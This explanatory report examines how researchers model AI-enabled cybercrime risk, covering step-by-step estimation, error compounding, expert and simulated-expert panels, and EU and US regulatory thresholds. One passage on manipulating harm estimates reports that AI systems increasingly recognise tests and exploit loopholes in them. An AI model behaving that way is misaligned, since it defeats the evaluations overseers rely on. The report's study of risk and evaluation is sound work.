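SaferAI was fairly confident that people answer narrow questions better. Specialists in its workshops had said that narrower questions were easier to reason about, and three elicitation studies published between 1988 and 1996 had found that decomposition produced better estimates. SaferAI conceded that these studies were old and might not apply to its kind of model. It treated the effect of combining the answers into a total as a separate issue, and said it did not know whether this would cancel the gain.

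One small experiment suggests that reviewers can at least check narrow estimates. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. The experiment had only one reviewer, but someone reviewing only an annual total would have had much less to check.

Some of SaferAI's questions, however, are broader than they look. An intruder may have to move from one machine to another several times, and SaferAI asks for a single probability that all of these moves succeed. If the first move works 60% of the time, and each of two later moves works 90% of the time because the intruder can reuse the same trick, the right answer is 49%. Murray and colleagues recognise that the specialist has to guess the number of moves and do this calculation mentally. They accepted harder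 questions to keep the model to at most 14 steps.

Another argument for narrow questions is that people asked for a total may picture quite different events, such as a flood of small frauds or a single disaster at a cloud provider. Narrow questions are supposed to give everyone the same scenario, so that they disagree only about the numbers. Yet SaferAI warns of nearly the opposite problem in its own methodology paper. Specialists answering questions about small components may each imagine a different mechanism, and the combined result may then describe no coherent attack. A question about the overall outcome avoids this because it means the same thing whatever route each specialist has in mind.

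Experts who estimate the total harm may imagine different scenarios from one another, but each at least has a single scenario in mind. An expert who answers 50 narrow questions over several weeks may imagine different scenarios for different questions. Taking each simulation run from a single expert avoids mixing different people's scenarios, but it can't make that expert's answers consistent with one another.

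SaferAI also conceded that varied interpretations might be useful. Crowds often forecast well because their members make different assumptions, and averaging direct estimates would average over those assumptions too. SaferAI had no good counterargument and had not tested the idea.

The strongest argument for estimating each step is that it shows where the damage comes from, which a company or government needs to know to reduce it and can't learn from a total. Murray and colleagues calculate each factor's contribution by taking the logarithm of its increase. In the invented example, AI multiplied the number of gangs and the success rate by 1.5 each, and attempts per gang and damage per success by 1.2 each. The logarithms of these four numbers add up to the logarithm of 3.24, the overall increase. The number of gangs and the success rate each account for about 34% of the increase, and the other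 two factors for about 16% each. Across SaferAI's nine scenarios, most of them estimated by simulated experts, no factor was consistently the most important, and attempts per attacker never ranked first.

SaferAI argues that an explicit structure makes it clearer where specialists disagree about what drives the total than simply asking for their opinions does. But the breakdown is only as accurate as the structure. It attributes none of the increase to causes the modelers left out, and if the number of gangs grows because attacks succeed more often, it attributes the resulting increase to the number of gangs rather than to the success rate.

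Nobody in this exchange could point to a direct test of the two methods. SaferAI had not asked its specialists to estimate the total for comparison with the calculated one, because it lacked the time and the money to pay them. Completing a single model already takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. SaferAI hopes to use both methods in future and to treat a gap between the results as a sign that some part of the decomposition is unrealistic. The critic, who claimed no deep knowledge of risk modeling, welcomed better data on narrow questions for forecasters to consider when they estimate the total.

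### How errors multiply

Part of the dispute concerns the way errors multiply. If each of the ten estimates in SaferAI's ransomware model were 1.5 times too high, their product would be about 58 times too high (1.5¹⁰), even though an error of that size would be acceptable in any single estimate.

This is the worst case, in which every error is in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, many of them will cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the typical size of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The square root of ten is about 3.16, so the product of ten estimates, each off by a factor of 1.5, will typically be off by a factor of 1.5³·¹⁶, or about 3.6.

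As a rough test, estimating each step helps if it produces a smaller error than estimating the total directly. A step-by-step calculation that is wrong by a factor of 3.6 is a clear improvement if specialists who estimate the total are typically wrong by a factor of ten, but it is worse if they are typically wrong by a factor of two. For AI-assisted crime, nobody knows how large the error is for either method.

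Assuming that the errors are independent probably also understates the error in the product. A specialist who overrates AI will probably overrate its help with writing malicious software, avoiding detection and choosing victims. Even a moderate correlation of 0.5 between every pair of the ten errors would raise the typical error in the product to about 20-fold.

Looking only at the ratio between the totals with and without AI, as SaferAI prefers, still leaves mistakes about AI's effect. If specialists overestimate that effect by only 10% for each of ten factors, the calculated uplift will be about 2.6 times its true value.

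Halstead and Righetti kept their worm model short partly for this reason. They cite evidence that breaking a question into parts improves forecasts in some cases, but also evidence that simple models generally match or beat complex ones when data are sparse. Extra parameters tend to be correlated, which amplifies errors, and each one gives the modelers another choice that can affect the result without readers noticing. A drawback of the simple model is that it has no separate entry for the number of attackers in each class, so anyone estimating whether at least one hobbyist would release a worm has to allow for how many hobbyists there are. Halstead and Righetti later thought a separate entry might have been better.

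### When steps share a cause

Multiplying the estimates for each step can also give the wrong total even when every estimate is correct. For example, an attack might have five steps, which skilled attackers each pass with probability 0.9 and unskilled attackers with probability 0.1. If half of the attackers are skilled, the average at every step is 0.5, and multiplying the five averages gives a success rate of about 3%. But 59% of the skilled attackers and almost none of the unskilled ones will complete all five steps, so the true rate is about 30%.

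Multiplying the averages is misleading because skill affects all five steps. Anyone who has passed the first step is probably skilled, and so is likely to pass the next, but multiplying treats each step as if a new, randomly chosen attacker took over.

SaferAI's procedure can deal with this because its specialists estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did. In the example, the chance of passing the first step is 50%. Of the attackers who pass it, 90% are skilled, so the group's chance of passing the second is 82%. That chance rises to 89% at the third step and about 90% at the last two. Multiplying these five figures gives the correct answer, about 30%.

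This result requires each estimate to take account of all the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues argue that asking only about the previous step is equivalent, because an attack that has failed anywhere cannot succeed overall. That is right if specialists understand "the previous step worked" to mean that the attacker has passed every step so far. If they take the words literally and ignore the earlier steps, they will answer 82% for each step after the first, and the product will be 23%, which is still much better than 3%.

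The harder requirement is for specialists to remember, at every step, that the weaker attackers have dropped out. A specialist who keeps picturing the average attacker will answer 50% each time and end up back at 3%, while one who pictures a skilled attacker from the start will reach 59%. SaferAI narrows the gap by building each model around one class of attacker, so it never averages hobbyists with intelligence agencies, but a class such as organised criminal gangs still contains a wide range of ability.

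Modelers could account for the range in attackers' skill explicitly. In a Bayesian network, they can add a variable for skill with arrows to every step, calculate the success rate separately for skilled and unskilled attackers, and average the two. Murray and colleagues describe this option but left it out of the cyber models to keep them simple.

Conditioning each step on earlier ones also doesn't account for links between the formula's main factors. More people would probably attempt a crime that succeeds more often, but Murray and colleagues say their models don't capture this link. Suppose each of the four main factors is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below its average, and all four always move together. Expected damage is then about 2.6 times the product of the averages. Using one expert's estimates for each simulation run captures some of this effect, because an expert who expects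 AI to have large effects will give high values throughout. But the simulation still draws each factor independently within that expert's ranges.

Ignoring a shared cause makes an estimate too low when an attacker must pass every step, but too high when any one of several events is enough. Halstead and Righetti combine five classes of attacker, and a worm from any one class is enough. If each class had a 10% chance of releasing a worm and the classes were independent, the chance of at least one worm would be 41%. If all five depended on the same thing, such as whether a usable flaw existed in Windows that year, the chance could be as low as 10%. In a model that combines events in both ways, it may be hard to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

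*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the subject. Several of its authors work at SaferAI. According to the paper, most current models assume that factors are independent, which is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But estimating the correlations takes a lot of work, because five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45, each with its own possible correlation.

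SaferAI left out correlations for the same reason. It could have used copulas, functions that link separate probability distributions with a chosen strength of dependence, but specialists would have had to estimate that strength, and poor estimates might be worse than assuming independence. The critic thought that assuming independence mattered less than omitting any consideration that could drastically change the total.

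### One study that used both methods

Halstead and Righetti's study of computer worms comes closest to a comparison, though its panel was small. Of the 33 people they invited, 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025, two of the experts only in part. In December and January, 4 experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second survey. It repeated only the questions about attackers' capability and willingness, and extended the period they covered from three months to twelve. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research that left out the authors' own estimates, and they could not discuss their answers with one another.

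The direct questions were about damage in 2026. Respondents answered each one twice, first assuming no further progress in AI and then assuming that AI could help lone hackers write elite exploits.

| Estimate | Group | No further AI progress | AI writes elite exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
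| Direct: expected damage from all worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |
| Risk model: expected damage from the first major worm | Authors and both groups | – | roughly $1–10 billion more than without the progress |

*Figures for the two groups are medians.*

The direct estimates of AI's relative effect are similar. The estimated chance of a very damaging worm rises by a factor of 3 to 3.5, and expected total damage rises by a factor of 3.3 to 4.5.

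The direct answers about a $10 billion worm can also be compared with the risk model in dollars. Assuming that such a worm would cause between $10 billion and $100 billion of damage, Halstead and Righetti converted the panel's baseline probabilities into expected damage of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. If AI made such worms more frequent but no more destructive, those figures would rise by about $6 billion and $2 billion. Both increases fall within the risk model's range of $1–10 billion.

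The direct estimates of total damage fit much less well. The experts' estimates imply that AI would add $52 billion a year, and the superforecasters' imply $23 billion. Some difference is expected, because these totals include every worm in a year, not just the first. But even the baseline totals of $10–15 billion are about ten times what history suggests. WannaCry and NotPetya were the only worms of this kind to cause at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, and their combined damage averages somewhat under $1 billion a year over that period. Including smaller worms would raise the average only slightly, because a few of the largest worms normally cause most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti found the panel's baseline totals implausible and gave more weight to its other estimates.

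The way the researchers asked the question may explain part of the excess. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage. The researchers multiplied each probability by the damage in its range and added up the results, and respondents could then change the total if it looked wrong. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to expected annual damage, at least as much as the historical average. Few people can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, but choosing one over the other could change the total by billions of dollars. A direct estimate of total harm can therefore depend on one uncertain number, as can an estimate built up from the steps of an attack.

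This weakens the critic's case somewhat, because the least believable figures in the study came from asking about the total. But the agreement between the other figures doesn't prove that the risk model is right. The same panel supplied the direct estimates and many of the model's inputs, and the authors supplied the damage per worm for both calculations. For the risk model, they assumed anything from $1 billion to $150 billion, a range so wide that two rough estimates would be very likely to overlap. The authors also tried two probability curves for the panel's answers about capability and willingness. The median results typically differed by less than 20%, so the choice of curve mattered much less than the range of damage.

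The authors, the experts and the superforecasters in the study usually arrived at totals within a factor of ten of one another, but they differed substantially over which attackers would be responsible, especially once AI could write elite exploits. This is the opposite of the feared pattern, in which agreement about steps hides disagreement about the total. Asking only for the total would not have revealed the disagreement over attackers, which matters because a safeguard that stops lone hackers from misusing a public AI system may do little against a state that can steal the system or build its own.

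### Several models instead of one

If neither method is clearly better, modelers can use both, along with others. Jackson and colleagues describe an emerging consensus at the workshop that the field will need several models of the same risks. Some participants also doubted that more detail was worthwhile with such poor data, because a very detailed model can look accurate even when its results depend heavily on a few poorly supported assumptions.

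Models serve different purposes, which is one reason to want more than one. A model built to give a regulator a cautious estimate of total harm may do badly at showing a security team which causes matter most, and vice versa.

Using several imperfect models also lets modelers check each against the others. Weather forecasters combine many models by Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk modelers can't yet weight theirs this way, because their models have no record of successes and failures. They can still build models on different assumptions and look at where the results diverge. If a step-by-step model of an attack gives a much lower figure than a panel's direct estimates of the total harm, the modelers can ask the panel what it considered that the model omits.

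Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on rankings may be more useful for decisions than an accurate total. Suppose a step-by-step model estimates that better email filtering would prevent $30 million of damage a year, faster software updates $20 million and more frequent backups $10 million. A model based on direct estimates gives $600 million, $300 million and $100 million for the same measures. The second model's figures are 10 to 20 times as high, but both models rank email filtering first. If a third model ranked backups first, its builders would want to find out which of its assumptions was responsible.

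Agreement between models is better evidence when they have little in common. Two teams that use the same benchmark, catalogue of attack steps and few specialists may produce matching rankings because they share the same mistakes. SaferAI's nine models all have the same four-part structure, so they could not serve as independent checks on one another even if they covered the same crime. Halstead and Righetti's two methods differ more, but both relied on the same panel and damage figures.

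A ranking also doesn't show whether a measure is worth its cost. The step-by-step model and the direct estimates in this example both rank better email filtering first. But if a government could require it at a cost of $100 million a year, it would be well worth the cost under the direct estimates and not worth it under the step-by-step model.

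## How expert reviewers and governments have treated the models

### A review written by some of the modelers

The workshop that recommended using several models is also the closest thing to a collective expert review of this work. Its 22 participants came from AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modeling and AI governance. Jackson and colleagues combined the discussion with their own later analysis and published the paper in September 2026. They describe support for ideas with phrases such as "broad agreement" and "some workshop participants" but give no counts, so it is often unclear whether a conclusion came from most of the group, a few members or the later analysis.

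Six of the paper's eleven authors had helped build the models it compares, which are SaferAI's cyber scenarios and the Berkeley team's Bayesian network. The six included all four people who wrote the first draft. A seventh had developed another method, which the paper calls "robust and defensible".

Jackson and colleagues wanted to list the field's open questions. Unlike the panel that reviewed the WASH-1400 reactor study, they did not recheck any of the published estimates. Their criticisms deserve some weight because they are largely admissions about their own work, but their favourable judgments deserve less.

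The reviewers describe quantitative risk modeling as a set of promising proposals that is not yet a reliable basis for governance. Modelers can't simply borrow a method from another industry. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but nobody can do this for an AI system that people use for almost anything. The reviewers also warn that the field may produce models "of dubious value" if it has no agreed standards for checking them. Even so, they think building a model is useful before anyone trusts its numbers, because the work exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence.

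The workshop discussion also suggested that many current models give something closer to a lower bound, which would make them a poor guide for a regulator enforcing a limit on harm.

### Who should check a risk model, and who should see it

Some participants thought that AI developers should have to produce at least the basic risk models for their own systems. Outside evaluators would then challenge or extend these models using independent information. An organisation that provides services to developers should not later audit them, and Jackson and colleagues suggest research into assigning evaluators at random so that developers can't pick lenient ones. By this standard, their own paper can't count as an independent audit of the SaferAI and Berkeley models. Their first recommendation is to build up organisations that could carry out such an audit.

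They also recommend publishing the broad findings but sharing the detailed scenarios and figures only with trusted technical bodies, because some of those details might help an attacker. Participants thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its individual numbers, which are more sensitive and less likely to apply elsewhere.

Withholding parameters is hard to reconcile with the argument that outsiders can audit explicit numbers. Someone who can't see how many attempts a year the ransomware model assumes can't try a different figure. Tiered disclosure would let only a small group of insiders make that check, so it would matter a great deal who chose them.

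Developers may also have good reasons to keep quiet. A company that reveals a dangerous scenario before anyone has a defence against it could face lawsuits or bad publicity. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for good-faith disclosures, along with shared systems for reporting incidents.

Participants looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, as an example of how to combine the results of rival models. They were aware of its weaknesses. The panel works by consensus, so governments that prefer low estimates can press for them, and Jackson and colleagues think its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change. AI companies would have similar reasons to favour low figures. A smaller and more specialised body might work faster, but it could struggle to win trust or get the information it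 needed.

### What the European Code of Practice requires

European rules give risk modeling an official role. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with them. The relevant part of the Code is the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

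A company that signs the Code must write scenarios for each large-scale risk from its AI. It must then use methods that are at least "state of the art" to model the risk based on those scenarios and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Jackson and colleagues object that the Code does not define which methods qualify, and they see no consensus among experts.

The Code accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative estimates, so it permits a calculation like SaferAI's but does not require one. Its examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pairing of "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. A company can therefore meet its duty to estimate probability with the kind of word that the NATO officers interpreted so differently.

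Under the Code, companies must also decide whether each risk is acceptable, based mainly on what an AI system can do. They must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the system has not reached. They may add risk estimates to the definition of a tier, but for the risks that the Code itself specifies, they may not replace the capability tiers with another criterion. They may describe the harm qualitatively, but they must estimate when they will have a system that passes the highest tier reached so far, for instance as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

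Estimates of harm can still influence the decision. A company must justify its claim that the tiers keep risks acceptable and allow a safety margin for errors in its assessment. One suggested consideration is the accuracy of similar past assessments, but this is hard to apply because the field has almost no record of tested predictions.

The company must report its estimates, assumptions and uncertainties to the European AI Office, normally by the time it releases the system. It can send the report through a secure channel instead of publishing it, so outsiders may never learn whether it relied on one of the published models. The AI Office will need specialists to judge the reports, and the experts who led the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

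### American laws and bills

California and New York have been more specific about the size of the harms their laws cover. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues describe as those that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must publish their risk assessments and the measures they are taking. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents.

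Jackson and colleagues mention no duty under either law to state a probability. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes these two laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Jackson and colleagues see the California and New York laws as part of a move towards measurable risk thresholds. The laws do set a measurable threshold for severity, but the word "plausibly" doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. One AI system might create a one in ten chance per year of a $1 billion loss, and another a one in 10,000 chance. The expected losses would be $100 million and $100,000 a year, and a company could argue that both risks, only one or neither was plausible.

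A legal threshold for a single event also fits some published models much better than others. SaferAI's ransomware baseline is about 128 successful attacks a year, each costing $0.8 million. If AI made such attacks ten times as common, the total would pass $1 billion a year, though no single attack would come near that figure. The worm study and the biology survey are closer to the legal question because they concern the chance of a single very harmful event.

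The 50-death and $1 billion figures have spread beyond California. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential bill drafted by Anthropic set the threshold for blocking an AI model at over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft federal Great American AI Act also largely follows the states' definition of catastrophic risk.

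*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious federal bills that were under discussion in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to test AI systems. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The comparison does not mention any requirement in the bills to estimate the probability of harm.

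One provision of the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, make companies specify and obey limits on how fast their systems' capabilities grow. These limits would probably need to be numerical. Like the European tiers, they concern capability rather than damage.

Independent checking may arrive sooner than quantification. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could be hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a federal proposal to rely on private assessors, which would require building an industry from scratch. Government assessment might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier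 companies to cover, but CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

Probability could also enter American law indirectly. Senators discussed a "duty of care" in September, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The duty would let the commerce secretary ask for proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

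"Reasonable" need not involve arithmetic, but American negligence law has a famous formula for it. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that someone should take a precaution if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the loss and *L* its size. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. It saves $10 million in expected losses, so the formula favours it. At a 0.1% chance it would save only $1 million, and the formula would not. A dispute about reasonable care could then turn on the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which is the sort of figure the risk models try to supply and the sceptics say nobody can justify.

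### Official use of the estimates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the main intergovernmental review of the evidence, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its contributors include people on both sides of the debate over quantifying AI risk. SaferAI's Malcolm Murray was a chapter lead, Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group.

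In his foreword, Yoshua Bengio says the 2026 edition used research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. The institute also ran the biology survey, so official readers are already seeing some of its forecasting work. This does not mean that governments are basing policy on the survey's 1.5% figure, and the report makes no policy recommendations. In another foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks". Bengio and colleagues find that the harms from criminal use of AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

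Jackson and colleagues discuss regulatory use of risk models mostly as something for the future. They give no example of a regulator or developer adopting or rejecting a particular published estimate. But they were not surveying such uses, and a company could cite an estimate in a confidential report to the AI Office without their knowing.

### Capability thresholds and harm thresholds

Governments ask companies to consider severe harm but let them describe its likelihood in words. Companies mostly use capability thresholds to decide on safeguards and release, and the European Code requires tiers of the same kind. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees signs of a consensus that regulation should focus on having companies adopt and publish such frameworks.

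The modelers object that a capability is a source of risk and not a measure of it. In the biology survey, for example, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% a year to 0.4% when experts assumed better safeguards and compulsory screening, although the AI's underlying ability was the same. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to judge whether those safeguards have reduced the danger enough. Jackson and colleagues add that ignoring attackers' motives and victims' defences can make a risk look larger or smaller than it is.

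One reason to keep capability thresholds is that a company can test its own system before release, but it can't observe how many gangs will use it and has little control over how well their victims are defended. SaferAI itself advises against basing decisions on its exact totals.

Capability thresholds also let companies act before they are sure a system is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new systems with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the systems would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Under a limit on expected harm, these companies would first have had to estimate how many novices would try and how many people they would kill. The European Code cites the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available scientific data.

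*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes fixed government hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, modelled on the categories for American nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory that handles a dangerous germ must take the precautions for its level whether or not anyone has calculated the annual chance of an outbreak. The proposal's rationale is that without a common scale, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts have more trouble deciding who is liable. The government would set the levels, which addresses the common complaint that companies write their own capability thresholds.

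Harm estimates may also be easier to manipulate. If a developer lowered each of ten multiplied factors by 10%, every one of them might still look reasonable, but the total would fall by about 65% (0.9¹⁰ is roughly 0.35). Capability tests have a similar weakness, since Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests. But an outside evaluator can repeat a test on the same system, which is much easier than checking the developer's assumption about the number of criminal gangs.

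The two kinds of threshold can be combined by using a risk model to set the capability threshold. SaferAI's 2025 pilot, in which specialists linked the hardest Cybench task an AI could solve to a criminal group's chance of success, shows how this might be done. A company that wanted to add safeguards before its AI raised that chance above 40% could use the specialists' answers to find the task at which the estimate passed 40%, then test whether each new system solved it. The test would be repeatable, but the choice of task would depend on uncertain estimates. For an AI that solved nearly every task, the specialists' estimates ran from 40% to 65%. If the lowest was right, the company could wait until its AI had almost finished the benchmark, but if the highest was right, it would have to act much earlier.

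## Whether experts and simulated experts can supply the inputs

The estimates of 40% to 65% in that example came from a two-hour online workshop. For the pilot in March 2025, Murray and colleagues invited 20 people who knew both AI and cybersecurity. Eleven accepted, two later dropped out, and two more left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The team then discarded the answers of two participants who had misunderstood the questions.

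SaferAI's ransomware study required far more work from its participants. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine (21%) took part, whereas 55% of those invited to the pilot had accepted. Each participant made about 50 estimates per round, in their own time and with written reasons. To limit the workload, SaferAI did not ask about steps at which criminals without AI already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

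Nine people who agree to spend weeks estimating AI's effects on cybercrime may not be typical of their profession, since specialists who already think AI matters there are probably more willing to take part. The participants and researchers also overlap. One participant in the pilot co-wrote the pilot study, and at least three others later co-wrote the nine-scenario report. Williams and colleagues had a panel of 46 experts for their biology survey. With that many people, one strange answer barely moves the median, but a larger panel doesn't correct a mistake that most of its members share.

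### Agreement within a group

The pilot shows that a panel can easily reach agreement without getting closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues split the participants into two groups and gave them 15 minutes per puzzle, including five minutes of discussion between their first and second estimates. The fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, involved breaking out of a restricted programming environment. Five participants gave usable estimates of the chance that the criminals would create working malware with an AI system that could solve this puzzle.

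| | Group A | Group B | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 40%, 55%, 60% | 32%, 35% | 18 points |
| After discussion | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 25 points |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but moved the two groups further apart. Everyone in group B agreed on 33%, but the two groups can't both be right, so agreement within a group doesn't show that its estimate is correct.

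Discussion can still clear up simple misunderstandings, as SaferAI intended. On the easiest puzzle, one member of group B lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%, close to everyone else's. The numbers alone don't show whether that person had recognized an error or just deferred to the others.

Participants also made different assumptions about details the question left out. Some assumed the AI could solve the puzzle every time, while others assumed it had done so once. They asked how well the company defended itself and how long the criminals had. Several felt some pressure to raise their estimate at each step because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

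### What the experts' uncertainty reveals

Murray and colleagues had no correct answers to score the nine ransomware specialists against, so they used a weaker test of whether each specialist gave wider ranges on questions where their best guess was further from the group average. Someone who knows that colleagues disagree, and has no better information than they do, should usually be less certain. The team calculated a rank correlation for each specialist, which is 1 if the widest ranges always go with the largest disagreements and 0 if the two are unrelated. The results ran from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38. Some specialists adjusted their ranges sensibly, while others seem to have been overconfident or too cautious throughout.

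A high score on this test does not indicate accuracy. Suppose eight specialists expect AI to raise the number of gangs to about 30, the ninth says 12 with a narrow range, and the true answer is 12. The ninth will look overconfident on the test despite being the only one who is right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all nine could be far from the truth.

Two sets of answers looked odd. One specialist gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability, which could reflect carelessness or a considered view that the factor doesn't depend on AI.

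The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If a step succeeds 60% of the time without AI, AI can raise that rate by at most two-thirds, but one specialist may expect ten gangs to become 15 while another expects 100.

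This matters because three of the four main risk factors are quantities. In the human panel's results, more than three-quarters of the simulated values for total risk were below the average, because a minority of very high values pulled it up. Recruiting a different ninth specialist could have changed the headline figure considerably.

### From puzzles to crimes

The pilot's two groups looked at the same puzzles but disagreed about how much an AI system that could solve them would help criminals. Group A reasoned that a system that could solve the harder puzzles would help a great deal, because many criminal gangs have limited technical skill. Group B thought that a puzzle is a tidy, isolated problem, while making malware that works inside a real company means handling many connected problems at once. It also thought that few criminals know how to use a language model well.

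The most basic objection to SaferAI's inputs is that a benchmark score is measured, but inferring a criminal's chance of success from it takes judgment. Murray and colleagues call the distance between the score and the chance of success the "inference gap". They suggest that the largest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which tests are meaningful, rather than from having too few tests.

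Ranking the puzzles by the fastest human team's time is also doubtful. Participants pointed out that a puzzle can take hours because it is tedious or because it depends on one obscure fact. One member of group A gave criminals a 45% chance with an AI that could solve the second puzzle, but only 40% with one that could solve the supposedly harder third. Tasks that are harder for humans aren't always harder for AI systems, so the hardest task a system can solve is an imperfect description of its ability.

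In the nine-scenario project, Murray and colleagues sometimes had to make even larger inferences. They had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or money, so they inferred how much AI helps with it from tests of hacking. Jackson and colleagues report a widely held view at their workshop that developers should tailor benchmarks to particular risk scenarios. They consider existing benchmarks most useful for showing that an ability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or harmful its use would be.

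SaferAI accepts much of this. In its pilot report, it concluded that building more puzzles of the same kind would not help, and recommended uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI. It also proposed combining tests that have different weaknesses and studying why experts disagree about what a test shows.

SaferAI still defends benchmarks as a starting point. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers spy on their usual targets with and without AI. A trial can also assess only existing AI, whereas a benchmark may contain tasks that no system has solved yet, and experts can consider what solving them would imply. The team examined about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model for grading.

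These are good reasons to ask experts about future systems, but they don't make the answers reliable. The choice of benchmark may affect the answers. Specialists' estimates of uplift rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because BountyBench uses real software flaws, which makes it more relevant to crime, or because the five tasks SaferAI chose from it covered a wider range of difficulty.

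Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because Jackson and colleagues expect baselines to become harder to establish as criminals use AI in ways that investigators can't see. Researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only by recruiting volunteers and withholding AI from some of them. Experts also need data from tests and incidents to calibrate their judgments, and they struggle to give informed numbers without it.

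### Replacing the specialists

The ransomware panel produced about 450 estimates per round for a single scenario. SaferAI could not find enough specialists to repeat this for the other eight scenarios, so those eight models use simulated experts.

Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialist roles, or "personas". For each estimate, they told each persona to break the benchmark task into steps, judge how hard the steps were, make a first estimate, consider what its uncertainty range implied and then settle on an answer. They used one round because a second had made little difference in early trials.

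They could compare simulated and human experts only on ransomware against smaller companies, the one scenario that had both:

- On probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human specialists on average and never more than 15% away.
- On quantities, they often gave lower figures, by as much as 70%.
- On total risk, the human specialists expected much larger increases from AI, in places more than ten times as large.

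The three results are consistent, because if two of the quantities in the formula are each 70% lower, the total is 91% lower. The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a probability can't exceed 100% and both panels started from the same baseline.

SaferAI infers that its totals for the other scenarios may be systematically too low. The inference holds if the human specialists were right, but nobody knows whether they were. The simulated experts resembled the more conservative members of the human panel, who may have been more accurate.

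Some of the simulated answers were inconsistent with each other, regardless of the true uplift. The simulated experts were told that an AI able to solve a given task could also solve all the easier ones, yet for some risk factors they estimated a smaller uplift from the more capable AI. The human specialists' estimates generally rose with task difficulty, as they should. But the specialists had seen all five tasks side by side, which may have encouraged them to make their answers rise, so this pattern doesn't prove that their judgment was better.

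### How current AI came to reduce two risks

The simulated experts also produced the strangest result in the nine-scenario report, which was that the best AI of autumn 2025 lowered expected damage from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think it had two causes that worked together.

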